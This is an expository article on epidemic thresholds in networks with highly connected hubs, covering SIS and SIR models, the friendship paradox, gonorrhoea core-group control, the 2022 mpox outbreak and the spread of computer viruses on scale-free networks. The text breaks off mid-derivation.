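# Epidemic thresholds on networks with highly connected hubs, and the protection of hubs

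## How a spreading process is modelled on a network

An epidemic threshold is the rate of spread below which an infection dies out and above which it can persist or cause a large outbreak. The idea comes from the mathematics of infectious disease, but it applies to anything that copies itself from host to host, such as a computer worm. The threshold depends on how easily the infection passes, how long a host stays infectious, and who has contact with whom. In some populations, a few hosts have many times more contacts than the rest. Research since the 1970s, first on gonorrhoea and much later on computer viruses and the livestock trade, suggests that such hosts can bring the threshold close to zero. Protecting those few can then limit the spread more than protecting a far larger number chosen at random.

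### Susceptible, infected, recovered

Before that research, modellers mostly assumed that everyone has about the same number of contacts and is equally likely to meet anyone else. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) calls this homogeneous mixing. It makes the mathematics easy because any two infected people are interchangeable, so a few numbers describe the state of the whole epidemic, such as the shares of the population that are healthy and infected. Epidemiologists call these categories compartments. The classic scheme goes back to *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927), which found that an epidemic needs a minimum density of susceptible people to start.

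The simplest scheme that allows recovery is the SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), in which each host is either susceptible or infected. A susceptible host catches the infection from each infected contact at a rate β. An infected host recovers at a rate μ, regardless of its contacts' states, so it stays infectious for an average time of 1/μ. It becomes susceptible again as soon as it recovers. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the prevalence (the share of hosts infected at a given time) fluctuating around a constant level.

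The SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered) changes one step. A host that stops being infectious moves to a third compartment and stays there, because it is either immune or dead. Each infection permanently reduces the number of susceptible hosts, so an SIR outbreak always ends, and the main outcome of interest is the number of hosts infected before then.

The choice of model depends on whether recovery gives the host lasting immunity. Gonorrhoea does not, and Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026), in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, give it as a typical SIS disease. They also class computer viruses as SIS, because a machine cleaned by antivirus software can catch the same virus again without continuous protection. If the owner permanently fixes the vulnerability, the machine belongs in the SIR model, as do people who have had measles. Zhou, Fu and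 Wang, in *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, list influenza among the diseases for SIS, while Pastor-Satorras and colleagues use a variant of SIR with an added incubation stage for influenza-like illness. Both choices are defensible, since a person who recovers is protected for the rest of the season but not against every later strain.

### The threshold when all degrees are equal

A network model replaces the well-mixed population of the classical model with a map of contacts. A node is a unit that can catch the infection, such as a person, a farm or a computer. A link is a route of transmission between two nodes, and a node's degree, k, is its number of links. Zhou and colleagues point out that the classical model is a special case, the network in which every node is linked to every other. According to *Mixing patterns and the spread of close-contact infectious diseases*, contacts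 in the classical models are instantaneous, and two people who have just met are no more likely than any other pair to meet again. Links in a network usually represent lasting relationships.

On a network, the old belief about contacts becomes the claim that every node has a degree close to the mean degree, ⟨k⟩. The threshold then follows in a few lines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, write ρ for the prevalence, measure time in units of the average infectious period, and combine the two rates into one spreading rate, λ = β/μ. The SIS model becomes

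dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ)

The first term on the right is recovery, and the second is new infection. Each infected node has ⟨k⟩ links and transmits along each at rate λ, but the node at the other end becomes infected only if it is susceptible, which has probability 1 − ρ. This is a mean-field equation, meaning it treats nodes of the same degree as alike and ignores which nodes are linked.

Early in an outbreak ρ is tiny, 1 − ρ is practically 1, and the equation shrinks to dρ/dt = (λ⟨k⟩ − 1)ρ. The infection grows exponentially if λ⟨k⟩ is above 1 and fades exponentially if it is below. The epidemic threshold is therefore

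λc = 1/⟨k⟩

The reproduction number, R0, is the number of new infections a typical infected node causes early on, when almost all other nodes are susceptible. An infected node stays infectious for one unit of time and transmits at rate λ along each of its ⟨k⟩ links, so R0 = λ⟨k⟩. The condition λ > λc is therefore the same as R0 > 1.

In a network where every node has six links, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.167. At λ = 0.15 the infection dies out. At λ = 0.25, R0 is 1.5 and the infection spreads until new infections balance recoveries, which happens when the infected share ρ reaches 1 − 1/R0, or one third. Each infected node then infects one other on average before it recovers, because a third of its attempts land on nodes that are already infected. In the SIR model, the infection grows in much the same way at first, since few nodes have recovered yet. It starts to decline once the susceptible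 share falls below 1/R0, here two thirds.

A threshold of this kind is only sharp in an infinite population. In a real one chance matters, above all at the beginning, and Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress that R0 > 1 makes a large outbreak possible without guaranteeing it. How much chance matters is easy to work out in the well-mixed model. Let q be the probability that a single first case leads to nothing. The next event is either that case's recovery, with probability 1/(1 + R0), or a second infection, after which two independent chains must both die out. So

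q = 1/(1 + R0) + q² × R0/(1 + R0)

and the solution below 1 is q = 1/R0. With R0 = 1.5, two introductions in three fizzle out by luck alone. Luck also puts an end to every SIS infection in a finite population if one waits long enough, though well above the threshold in a large population the wait can be extremely long.

### How many nodes random immunization must protect

Suppose now that someone protects a share g of the nodes, chosen without regard to their degree. Each attempt at transmission meets a protected node with probability g, so the effective spreading rate drops from λ to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out once λ(1 − g) falls below λc. Solving for g gives the critical share

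gc = (λ − λc)/λ = 1 − 1/R0

This is the familiar formula for setting vaccination targets. An infection with R0 = 1.5 requires protecting one third of the population, and one with R0 = 4 requires protecting three quarters. The programme can be carried out without knowing anything about individuals.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested the formula by simulation. They linked each node in a ring to its six nearest neighbours, then moved one end of every link to a node picked at random. The resulting network had a mean degree of 6 and no hubs. They ran the SIS model on networks of between 10,000 and a million nodes, with λ set to 0.25. In each run they immunized a share of the nodes and infected half of the remaining susceptible ones. The infection disappeared once the immunized share reached about 0.385.

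The equal-degree formula gives 0.333. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani got a closer value, 0.36, by using an earlier estimate of 0.16 for this network's threshold instead of 1/6. They rightly call that fair agreement. Still, the formula underestimates the protection needed even on this network, because its degrees are only nearly equal.

### Unequal degrees

The degree distribution, P(k), is the share of nodes that have degree k. What follows relies on two summaries of it, the mean degree ⟨k⟩ and the second moment ⟨k²⟩, which is the average of the squared degrees. The variance of the degrees is ⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩², so the second moment equals the square of the mean if all nodes have the same degree and is larger otherwise. Squaring gives the largest degrees most of the weight in the second moment.

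In a random network, where every pair of nodes has the same small probability of a link, degrees follow a Poisson distribution and cluster tightly around the mean. With a mean of 6, the probability that a given node has 30 links is about two in a trillion, so a network of a million nodes almost certainly has none.

In many measured networks, by contrast, most nodes have few links, and a few nodes, the hubs, have many times the average. A common approximation is a power law, in which P(k) falls roughly as k to the power −γ. With γ = 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 300 times rarer than nodes with 10, a much slower decline than in a Poisson distribution. Networks of this kind, usually with γ between 2 and 3, are called scale-free. Researchers disagree about how many real networks are scale-free.

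In an infinite scale-free network with γ in that range, the mean degree is finite but the second moment is infinite. Real networks are finite, so they always have a largest degree, called the cut-off, which physical or social limits often reduce further. In the random power-law networks that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe, the cut-off grows with the number of nodes N as N to the power 1/(γ − 1). For a million nodes and γ = 2.5, the cut-off is of the order of 10,000 links.

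Networks with almost the same mean degree can differ greatly in how their links are distributed. In a made-up network where 990 nodes have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 200 each, the mean degree is 5.96, almost the same as in the even network above. But the hubs, which are one per cent of the nodes, hold about a third of all the link ends, and the second moment is about 416, compared with 36 for a network where every node has six links.

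### Where a link leads

An infection travels along links, and links lead to well-connected nodes more often than to others, so the members of a population are not equally likely to be the next host. *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do* (Feld, 1991) showed this using the friendships of eight girls at an American high school, which the sociologist James Coleman had recorded for a 1961 book. Two of the girls had one friend in the group, two had two, two had three and two had four. That makes ten friendships and, since each friendship has two ends, twenty link ends.

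| Friends per girl (k) | Girls | Share of girls | Link ends | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 6 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 8 | 40% |

A girl drawn at random has 2.5 friends on average. If a friendship is drawn at random instead and followed to one of its ends, the chance of arriving at a girl with four friends is 40 per cent rather than 25, because girls with four friends are counted four times and girls with one friend only once. The expected number of friends is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.0. Feld found the same pattern among all 146 girls at the school who had at least one mutual friendship, where the two averages were 2.7 and 3.4.

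The general rule comes from the same count. A network of N nodes has N·P(k) nodes of degree k, which own k·N·P(k) link ends out of N⟨k⟩ in all. A random link therefore leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, and the mean degree of the node it reaches is

Σ k × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + variance/⟨k⟩

For the eight girls, ⟨k²⟩ is 7.5, and 7.5/2.5 again gives 3.0. For the made-up network with ten hubs, the same ratio is about 70, nearly twelve times the mean degree. In *Ego-centered networks and the ripple effect*, Newman (2001) compares a hermit who has 10 acquaintances with a politician who has 1,000, and points out that the average person is a hundred times more likely to know the politician.

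Newman points out that one of the k links on the node just reached is the link that led there, so only k − 1 lead anywhere new. This correction matters in the SIR model, where the node at the other end of that link cannot catch the infection again, unlike in the SIS model, where it can be reinfected once it recovers.

Following a random link is slightly different from picking a random node and then one of its neighbours. Lee and Jo (2026) distinguish the two in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*. The mean degree of the node reached by a random link depends only on the degree distribution, while the mean for a random node's neighbour also depends on who is linked to whom. For the eight girls the difference is negligible (3.0 against 2.99). It is largest in a star, where one hub is linked to every other node and there are no other links. In a star of 101 nodes, a random link end belongs to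 the hub half the time, so the mean degree is 50.5. A random neighbour of a random node is almost always the hub, so the mean is about 99. If nodes link without regard to degree, the two means agree in a large network, and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ can be used for both.

This helps explain the missing few per cent in the simulation. After the rewiring, every node still had the three links whose near ends had stayed in place, plus a random number of incoming links that averaged three. The degrees therefore had a mean of 6 and a variance of about 3, and the mean degree of a node at the end of a link was 6 + 3/6, or 6.5. If the spread depends on the degree of the nodes that the infection reaches, R0 should be 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625 rather than 1.5. The share to immunize is then 1 − 1/1.625, or 0.385, the value that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found. The match to three digits is partly luck, because the calculation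 still treats neighbouring nodes as independent although they infect one another. But the estimate based on an R0 of 1.5 was too low for a systematic reason, even though this network had no hubs.

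## Gonorrhoea and the core group, from the 1970s to mpox

In 1972 the United States began testing as many women as possible for gonorrhoea, because many infected women have no symptoms and do not seek treatment. The prevailing view was that anyone sexually active could catch the disease and was therefore worth testing. Yorke, Hethcote and Nold calculated in *Dynamics and Control of the Transmission of Gonorrhea* (1978) that the programme had found about a third of the cases reported in women between 1973 and 1975. The programme also let modellers estimate R0, but the estimate did not fit the number of people who had the disease.

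### A prevalence that was too low

Hethcote and Yorke (1984), in *Gonorrhea Transmission Dynamics and Control*, set out the problem. Their chapter *A Simple Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics* applies the SIS model to a population in which everyone is alike, so that prevalence settles at 1 − 1/R0. By 1975 screening was finding an estimated 10 per cent of infections in women, which shortened the average infection by about as much. New infections in men were about 20 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and Hethcote and Yorke assumed the same for women. Prevalence is new cases multiplied by duration, so it should have fallen to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of its former level:

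1 − 1/(0.9R0) = 0.72 × (1 − 1/R0)

The solution is an R0 of 1.40, which implies that 29 per cent of the population at risk would be infected without screening.

Actual prevalence was far lower. Hethcote and Yorke estimated that there were 2 million infections a year among 20 million people at risk. If each infection lasts a month, about 167,000 people have gonorrhoea at any time, less than 1 per cent of those at risk. An infected person's contacts would therefore almost never have the disease already. Gonorrhoea does not appear to leave people immune either, so nothing else in the model could stop it from spreading further. If a prevalence of 1 per cent were enough to limit its spread, R0 would have to be barely above 1, and curing a tenth of the infected women should have eliminated the disease.

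Dropping the assumption that everyone is alike resolves the problem. In *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, Hethcote and Yorke define the core as the groups in which at least 20 per cent of members are infected. Many contacts in such groups cause no new infection because the partner is already infected, an effect called saturation. If half of the 167,000 infected people belonged to a core with a prevalence of 20 per cent, the core would have about 417,000 members, or 2 per cent of the population at risk. Yorke and colleagues had already concluded in 1978 that saturation in a core limits the number of cases, and that this core keeps gonorrhoea going.

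Hethcote and Yorke support the second claim by imagining that every member of the core became permanently immune. Outside the core, prevalence is stable despite hardly any saturation and a steady supply of infections from the core. Each case outside the core must therefore cause, on average, less than one further case outside it. With the core immune, the disease would die out everywhere. The argument is sound if saturation is the only thing that limits the spread of gonorrhoea. Partial immunity, for example, would weaken the argument.

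### Screening, tracing and vaccination in the models

Hethcote and Yorke built a two-group model to see what a core means for control. Core members meet a new partner every 5 days and everyone else every 50 days, and there are 50 people outside the core for each one inside. Infections last 25 days, and every encounter with an infected person transmits the infection. Prevalence settles at 28 per cent in the core and 3.8 per cent outside it. The core has only 13 per cent of the cases but causes 60 per cent of the infections.

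They then added one control measure at a time. The vaccine was hypothetical, with immunity lasting six months on average.

| Measure | Scale | Fall in new cases | Yearly cases prevented per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening at random | Half the population a year | 13.9% | 0.17 |
| Retesting patients some weeks after treatment | Half of patients | 25.3% | 0.67 |
| Tracing and curing people whom patients infected | 1% of new cases | 5.1% | 5.3 |
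| Tracing and curing people who infected patients | 1% of new cases | 11.0% | 12.3 |
| Vaccinating at random | 5% of the population a year | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Vaccinating patients after treatment | The same number of people | 59.4% | 7.3 |

The last column allows comparisons within each pair of measures but not between pairs, because the tracing figures include only infected people who were found and cured, while the screening figures include everyone tested. The better measure in each pair finds more core members without anyone having to know who they are. A person who has just had gonorrhoea is more likely than average to belong to the core, and someone who has passed it on is even more likely to. In this model, 60 per cent of infectors are core members, compared with 13 per cent of the people they infect.

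The percentages are not forecasts, since the two-group model has an overall prevalence of about 4 per cent, some five times what Hethcote and Yorke estimated for the United States. Their larger model, in *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, also separates women from men and infections with symptoms from those without. In the first of six sets of assumptions, finding and curing one infected woman prevented 16.3 cases if she had infected a patient, 6.5 if screening had found her, and 4.5 if a patient had infected her. Screening came second because it picks up infections without symptoms, which last much longer. The ranking was the same in all six sets, but the advantage of finding women who had infected patients was larger when the groups differed more. Cost could still change the choice of method, since screening had to test about fifty women to find one infection,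 but each test was cheap if the woman was already having an examination.

### The variance of partner-change rates

HIV made the same arithmetic urgent in the 1980s. May and Anderson (1988), in *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)*, divided a population by the number of new partners that each person acquires in a year, i. Early in an epidemic, people catch the infection in proportion to i, so the average new case has ⟨i²⟩/⟨i⟩ new partners a year, by the same count that gave the average number of friends at the end of a friendship. With m for the mean of i and σ² for its variance,

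R0 = p × D × (m + σ²/m)

where p is the probability of transmission to a partner and D is the duration of infectiousness in years. There is no need to subtract one for the partner who was the source, because the formula counts only partners acquired after infection.

This explains how gonorrhoea survives in the two-group model. The average person there has only 0.59 new partners in the 25 days an infection lasts, which would be too few to sustain transmission if everyone were equally active. Weighting people by their activity raises the figure to 1.25, which is the model's R0.

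Suppose that 2 per cent of people have 20 new partners a year, the other 98 per cent have one, and p × D is 0.3. The mean number of new partners is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.38, and the mean of the squares is 0.02 × 400 + 0.98 × 1, or 8.98. R0 is therefore 0.3 × 8.98/1.38, or about 1.95. Using the mean alone would give 0.41, which would wrongly imply that the infection cannot spread.

Random immunization must reach 1 − 1/1.95 of the population, or about 49 per cent. If a programme immunizes only core members, a share x of them, the condition for the infection to die out is

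0.3 × [8(1 − x) + 0.98]/1.38 < 1

which requires x to be above 0.55. Fifty-five per cent of the core is 1.1 per cent of the population, so the targeted programme needs about 45 times fewer doses. It does not have to find every core member, but it cannot fall far short. Immunizing half of the core leaves R0 at 1.08, and a random programme would then have to cover about 8 per cent of the population as well.

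### When the core mixes with itself

These results assume proportionate mixing, in which people choose partners without regard to how active those partners are, so active people are chosen in proportion to their activity. In the example, 29 per cent of everyone's partners belong to the core. May and Anderson warn that this assumption may overstate contact between the least and most active people, and therefore spread among the least active.

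Hethcote and Yorke addressed the problem by reserving a share of encounters for people of the same activity level and distributing the rest proportionately. They reserved 20 per cent in most of their runs, because the model usually gave prevalences that were too high when no encounters were reserved. Applying the same rule to the made-up population gives the following results.

| Partnerships reserved for one's own group | R0 | Random immunization needed | Share of the core needed | Core doses as a share of everyone |
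|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 49% | 55% | 1.1% |
| Half | 3.9 | 74% | 75% | 1.5% |
| All | 6.0 | 83% | 83% | 1.7% |

A core whose members mix mainly with each other is harder to clear by either method, but targeting it keeps its advantage. Everybody else benefits less. If the core is completely separate, the infection never leaves it, and the remaining 98 per cent gain nothing from the programme. A self-contained core can also sustain an infection that would die out according to the variance formula. When p × D is 0.1, for example, R0 is 0.65 under proportionate mixing and 2 in a closed core.

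### What happened in the field

Several surveys from the period found gonorrhoea as concentrated as the theory required. Brooks, Darrow and Day, whose work Hethcote and Yorke cite, found repeated infections in 492 of 7,347 patients at venereal disease clinics. Those 7 per cent accounted for 29.4 per cent of clinic cases and 21.6 per cent of all cases in the county. Part of that excess arises because a patient with repeated infections counts at least twice. Rothenberg's map of reported cases in upstate New York from 1975 to 1980 avoids this double counting. Residents of central urban areas had 16 to 20 times the background risk, and prevalence approached 20 per cent in some places.

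Such figures identify the core, but there is much less evidence that targeting it reduces the number of cases. In 1975 the American programme began asking treated patients to return after four to six weeks for another test. Clinics found gonorrhoea in 5 to 20 per cent of those who did. In Indiana more than 5 or 6 per cent tested positive, a higher yield than most providers got from first tests, and almost none of these cases were treatment failures. The state redirected its resources towards treated patients in 1976. Results varied between areas, and retesting continued only where it seemed effective.

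A high yield of positive tests is also a weaker result than a fall in infections. Reported gonorrhoea in the United States rose every year from 1957 to 1975 and then stayed roughly level. A reader of the two-group model might have hoped for a collapse in cases. The new strategy may have helped stop the rise, but Hethcote and Yorke do not claim that it did. Screening was expanding at the same time, young people were probably becoming more sexually active, and fear of genital herpes may have discouraged casual sex. Without comparison areas, nobody can tell how much retesting contributed. These models also leave out antibiotic resistance. In models that include it, concentrating treatment on the core group can cause cases to rebound.

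### The dispute over sexual networks

The variance formula gives most weight to people with very many partners, and surveys are least reliable about them. May and Anderson cite a 1987 British survey in which 296 heterosexual men reported more lifetime partners on average than 405 heterosexual women. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages have to match. Men may exaggerate, but May and Anderson thought the most likely reason was that the small sample had missed the women with the most partners, such as prostitutes.

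In *The Web of Human Sexual Contacts* (2001), Liljeros, Edling and colleagues concluded from a Swedish survey that the network of sexual contacts is scale-free. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani soon cited the finding in their case for targeted immunization, because an infinite scale-free network with a degree exponent γ of 3 or less has infinite variance in the number of contacts and no epidemic threshold.

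Jones and Handcock objected in 2003 that the exponents for sexual partners were above 3, which would make the variance finite and the threshold greater than zero. The Swedish study's team replied in *Distributions of number of sexual partnerships have power law decaying tails* that the two sets of estimates agreed. Liljeros and colleagues had plotted the share of people with at least k partners, and the exponent of that cumulative curve is one lower than the exponent of P(k). A cumulative exponent of 2.5 therefore corresponds to a γ of 3.5 and a finite variance, although it would imply an infinite variance if it were mistaken for γ. The team accepted that the variance was finite but maintained that the tails follow a power law, and that data on distinct partners in a single year cannot settle whether a threshold exists, since other factors also affect it.

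Neither side ended up defending an infinite variance for the one-year data. The point about the survey period has turned out to matter more. *Influence of network dynamics on the spread of sexually transmitted diseases* (2010) compares two simulated populations in which people have almost the same distribution of partners at any given moment but accumulate partners very differently over longer periods. A threshold calculated from accumulated partners therefore depends on the period the survey covers, and one-year partner counts may be a poor guide to the spread of an infection that lasts three weeks.

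*Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations* (2007) also objects to treating men and women as one network. It starts from surveys in which the two sexes have different exponents and argues for a two-sided network, with links only between men and women. *Cross-country structure of a sexual contact network* (2026) may help with the missing tail. It derives contacts from a commercial-sex review platform, which can capture people a household survey would miss, but only if they appear on the platform.

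The variance formula applies even when partner numbers don't follow a power law. In the made-up population, nobody has more than 20 partners a year, but R0 is still almost five times the value calculated from the mean alone.

### Mpox in 2022

The tail of the distribution became important in practice again in May 2022, when mpox, then called monkeypox, spread through countries where it had previously caused only sporadic outbreaks and had rarely passed from person to person. Earlier estimates of its R0 were below 1, and about 10 per cent of unvaccinated household members of a patient caught it. Most of the new cases were in men who have sex with men. Neither viral evolution nor the end of smallpox vaccination, two of the proposed explanations, accounted well for this concentration in one population.

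Endo, Murayama and colleagues (2022), in *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, proposed that the mpox virus had simply reached people with many partners for the first time. They took partner numbers from British national surveys of people aged 18 to 44. A power law fitted the data poorly for men who have sex with men and implied impossibly large numbers of partners, so they used a Weibull distribution, which also has a heavy tail but a finite variance. They then simulated chains of infection in which a person's chance of catching mpox was proportional to their number of partners, and each case stayed infectious for 21 days.

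If the transmission risk per partner was at least as high as the household figure, a single sexually acquired case among these men had a 20 to 50 per cent chance of starting an outbreak at least as large as the 728 cases seen by 31 May. If the first cases were people from the general population who had caught the virus in some other way, it would have taken 50 to 100 or more of them to give even a 1 to 20 per cent chance. Only about 100 imported cases had ever been recorded outside the endemic countries, which could explain why nothing similar had happened before. In the rest of the population, R0 stayed below 1 unless nearly every sexual contact transmitted the virus.

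Using only data from May, Endo and colleagues projected that an outbreak of more than 10,000 cases was highly likely without interventions or changes in behaviour. The count had passed 30,000 by 10 August. The projection came true, but that does not prove the mechanism, and the survey data on men who have sex with men came from only 409 people. Endo and colleagues describe their R0 values as qualitative. Their model also suggested that preventing transmission among men with more than about ten partners in three weeks would reduce R0 sharply, so that less demanding measures would be enough for everyone else.

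Cases then declined in many countries. Vaccination and more cautious behaviour probably contributed, but a heavy-tailed contact network can also cause a decline. May and Anderson pointed out in 1988 that an infection spreads among the most active people first. Once they are immune or no longer infectious, transmission can fall below the replacement level while most other people have never had the disease. *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (Murayama, Pearson and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to mpox. The idea may also apply to spread between countries. *Dynamic Landscape of Mpox Importation Risks Driven by Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that the number of countries with a first imported case rose quickly and then slowed, leaving many with none by the end of 2022.

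Genetic data from New York City provide a partly independent check. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* compares clusters of related mpox and HIV infections and finds similar distributions of cluster size, as expected if both viruses spread through the same heavy-tailed network. An earlier version, *Genomic epidemiology reveals 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City*, identified at least 200 introductions of mpox, of which 84 led to further transmission. The earliest introductions tended to produce the largest clusters, and the largest had probably begun before the city had identified a dozen cases. This study also leaves open whether the underlying network is scale-free.

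### Who counts as core

Hethcote and Yorke admit that no sharp line separates the core from everyone else, and their own criterion, a prevalence above 20 per cent, gives inconsistent answers. In one run of the eight-group model, prevalence among very active people without symptoms was 41 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, so both groups were core. If very active people with and without symptoms are combined, as a clinic would have to combine them, prevalence is 27 per cent for women and 12 per cent for men, so only the women are core. Other researchers define the core by behaviour, with very different cut-offs. *Estimation of the HIV Basic Reproduction Number in Rural South West Uganda* starts its highest risk category at more than two new partners a year. People also move in and out of the core as their lives change, so a list of its members would soon be out of date.

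Health services have often used demographic categories instead, and the objection about stigma is strongest here. Hethcote and Yorke name homosexual men and prostitutes as possible core groups. *Temporal and social aspects of gonorrhea transmission* attributes 27 per cent of the "force of infectivity" in Colorado Springs to black heterosexual men in the military who lived in the core areas. That measure adds up the days between a contact's last sexual exposure and treatment, so a group that waits longer for treatment scores higher even if its members have no more partners than anyone else. A high score may therefore partly reflect poor access to a clinic. These labels also cover many people with few partners. If the labels make people reluctant to seek treatment, infections last longer and R0 goes up.

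The alternatives in the gonorrhoea models avoid most of this. Retesting or vaccinating treated patients selects people by a recent infection and requires no judgement about who they are. Tracing infectors needs no demographic category either, though it relies on patients naming their partners. For mpox, *Epidemiology of Early Monkeypox Virus Transmission in Sexual Networks* (Vusirikala, Charles and colleagues, 2022) recommended working through sex-on-premises venues, dating apps and sexual health services, which reach people through what they do. The recommendation came from interviews with 45 patients in England early in the outbreak, not from a measured fall in cases.

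## Computer viruses and the vanishing threshold, 1991 to 2003

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled computer viruses on random graphs and found an ordinary epidemic threshold. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes how the group's models work. Each day there is some chance that an infected PC infects another, usually through a shared floppy disk, and some chance that its owner finds and removes the virus. In a simulation with 100 machines and an infection rate five times the removal rate, the virus climbed to a stable plateau. The equal-degree formula, 1 − 1/R0, gives a plateau of 80 machines.

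Real viruses were much less successful. IBM monitored several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies, and by 1995 fewer than 10 per cent of the thousands of known viruses had ever appeared on them. The viruses that did spread took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common affected only a small percentage of computers.

The IBM group explained the slow growth and low prevalence of viruses without reference to hubs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow growth to localized exchange of software. People swap disks with the same few colleagues, so a virus soon runs out of new machines nearby. The paper also suggests that prevalence is low in well-protected businesses because staff who find one infected machine go on to check its neighbours.

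Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, gave evidence that antivirus software, user training and central reporting limited the spread of viruses within companies. An average incident involved 3.4 PCs when the monitored companies first introduced these measures, and 1.6 in 1991. Kephart and White concluded that these companies were below the epidemic threshold and that viruses kept arriving from outside, where several of them were holding steady or becoming more common.

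### Long lives at low prevalence

In April 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani took up the puzzle with more recent data in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*. They analysed the records of 814 viruses that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* had reported between February 1996 and March 2000. They divided the viruses into file viruses, which infect programs; boot viruses, which copy themselves into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts; and macro viruses, which infect documents. For each group, they calculated the share of viruses still circulating a given time after they first appeared.

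Many viruses disappeared within two months. The share of survivors then fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses. With a lifetime of 14 months, 42 per cent of the viruses that survive the initial drop are still around a year later. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. The true lifetimes may have been longer, because the analysis included only viruses that both appeared and disappeared within the 50 months studied.

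The equal-degree model cannot easily explain how viruses survive so long while infecting so few computers. It predicts a prevalence of 1 − λc/λ, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, put the typical prevalence of surviving viruses at about one computer in 1,000, or less. The spreading rate λ would then have to exceed the threshold λc by no more than 0.1 per cent. Hundreds of viruses written by different programmers would not all fall within so narrow a range, though one might by chance. A virus with a spreading rate below the threshold would have a low prevalence, but it should also die out quickly.

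### A separate equation for each degree

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani dropped the assumption that all computers have about the same number of links. Many viruses travelled as e-mail attachments, and measurements suggested that the Internet was scale-free, with γ around 2.5. They therefore wrote one equation for each degree. If ρk is the share of nodes of degree k that are infected, and time is again in units of the average infectious period,

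dρk/dt = −ρk + λk(1 − ρk)Θ

where Θ is the probability that a link leads to an infected node. The equation has the same form as the equal-degree one, with k in place of ⟨k⟩ and Θ in place of ρ. It assumes that Θ is the same for every node, which holds if nodes link without regard to degree. When new infections balance recoveries, the left side is zero and

ρk = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

so nodes with more links are more likely to be infected.

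Θ itself depends on these shares. A random link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, by the count that gave the average number of friends at the end of a friendship, and that node is infected with probability ρk. Adding up over all degrees gives

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) × λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

This is a self-consistency condition, with Θ on both sides. One solution is always Θ = 0, which means that the infection is absent. An infection can persist only if there is another solution between 0 and 1.

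To see when there is one, think of the right side as a curve plotted against Θ. It starts at zero, rises ever less steeply, and is still below 1 when Θ = 1. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The curve therefore meets the line a second time only if it starts out steeper than the line. For very small Θ, the denominator 1 + λkΘ is practically 1 and the right side becomes λΘ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Its initial slope is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which exceeds 1 when λ is above

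λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

R0 depends on this same ratio in May and Anderson's formula for partner change. If all nodes have the same degree, the threshold is again 1/⟨k⟩.

In the made-up network with ten hubs, the threshold is 5.96/416, or 0.014, instead of the 0.168 calculated from the mean degree alone. At λ = 0.05, the self-consistency condition gives a Θ of 0.28. About 74 per cent of the hubs and 5 per cent of the other nodes are then infected at any time, for an overall prevalence of 6 per cent. If every node had the mean degree, R0 would be 0.3 and the infection would disappear.

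For a power law, the second moment ⟨k²⟩ is a sum of terms proportional to k² × k^(−γ). If γ is between 2 and 3, this sum grows roughly as the cut-off to the power 3 − γ, while the mean degree approaches a fixed value. At γ = 3, the second moment grows only with the logarithm of the cut-off. In an infinite network without a cut-off, ⟨k²⟩ is infinite and λc is zero, so any infection can persist, however weakly it spreads.

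The threshold returns above γ = 3. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, derive a value that, in the notation used here, is

λc = (γ − 3)/(m(γ − 2))

where m is the smallest degree in the network. With γ = 3.5 and m = 3, the mean degree is 5 and the threshold is 0.11, compared with 0.2 for equal degrees. Just above such a threshold, prevalence rises very slowly. Only when γ exceeds 4 does it rise in proportion to λ − λc, as it does with equal degrees.

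### Infections that leave immunity

May and Lloyd (2001), in *Infection dynamics on scale-free networks*, worked out the SIR case, in which the quantity to calculate is the number of nodes infected over the whole outbreak. A similar argument applies. Let φ be the probability that a link leads to a node that catches the infection at some point. In the mean-field approximation, a node of degree k escapes infection with probability exp(−λkφ), so

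φ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) × [1 − exp(−λkφ)]

For small φ the term in square brackets is close to λkφ, and a solution above zero again requires λ to exceed ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

This treatment still counts the link by which the infection arrived. Leaving that link out, as the SIR model requires, gives a more accurate condition. If T is the probability that an infected node transmits along a given link before it recovers, a large outbreak is possible only when T exceeds

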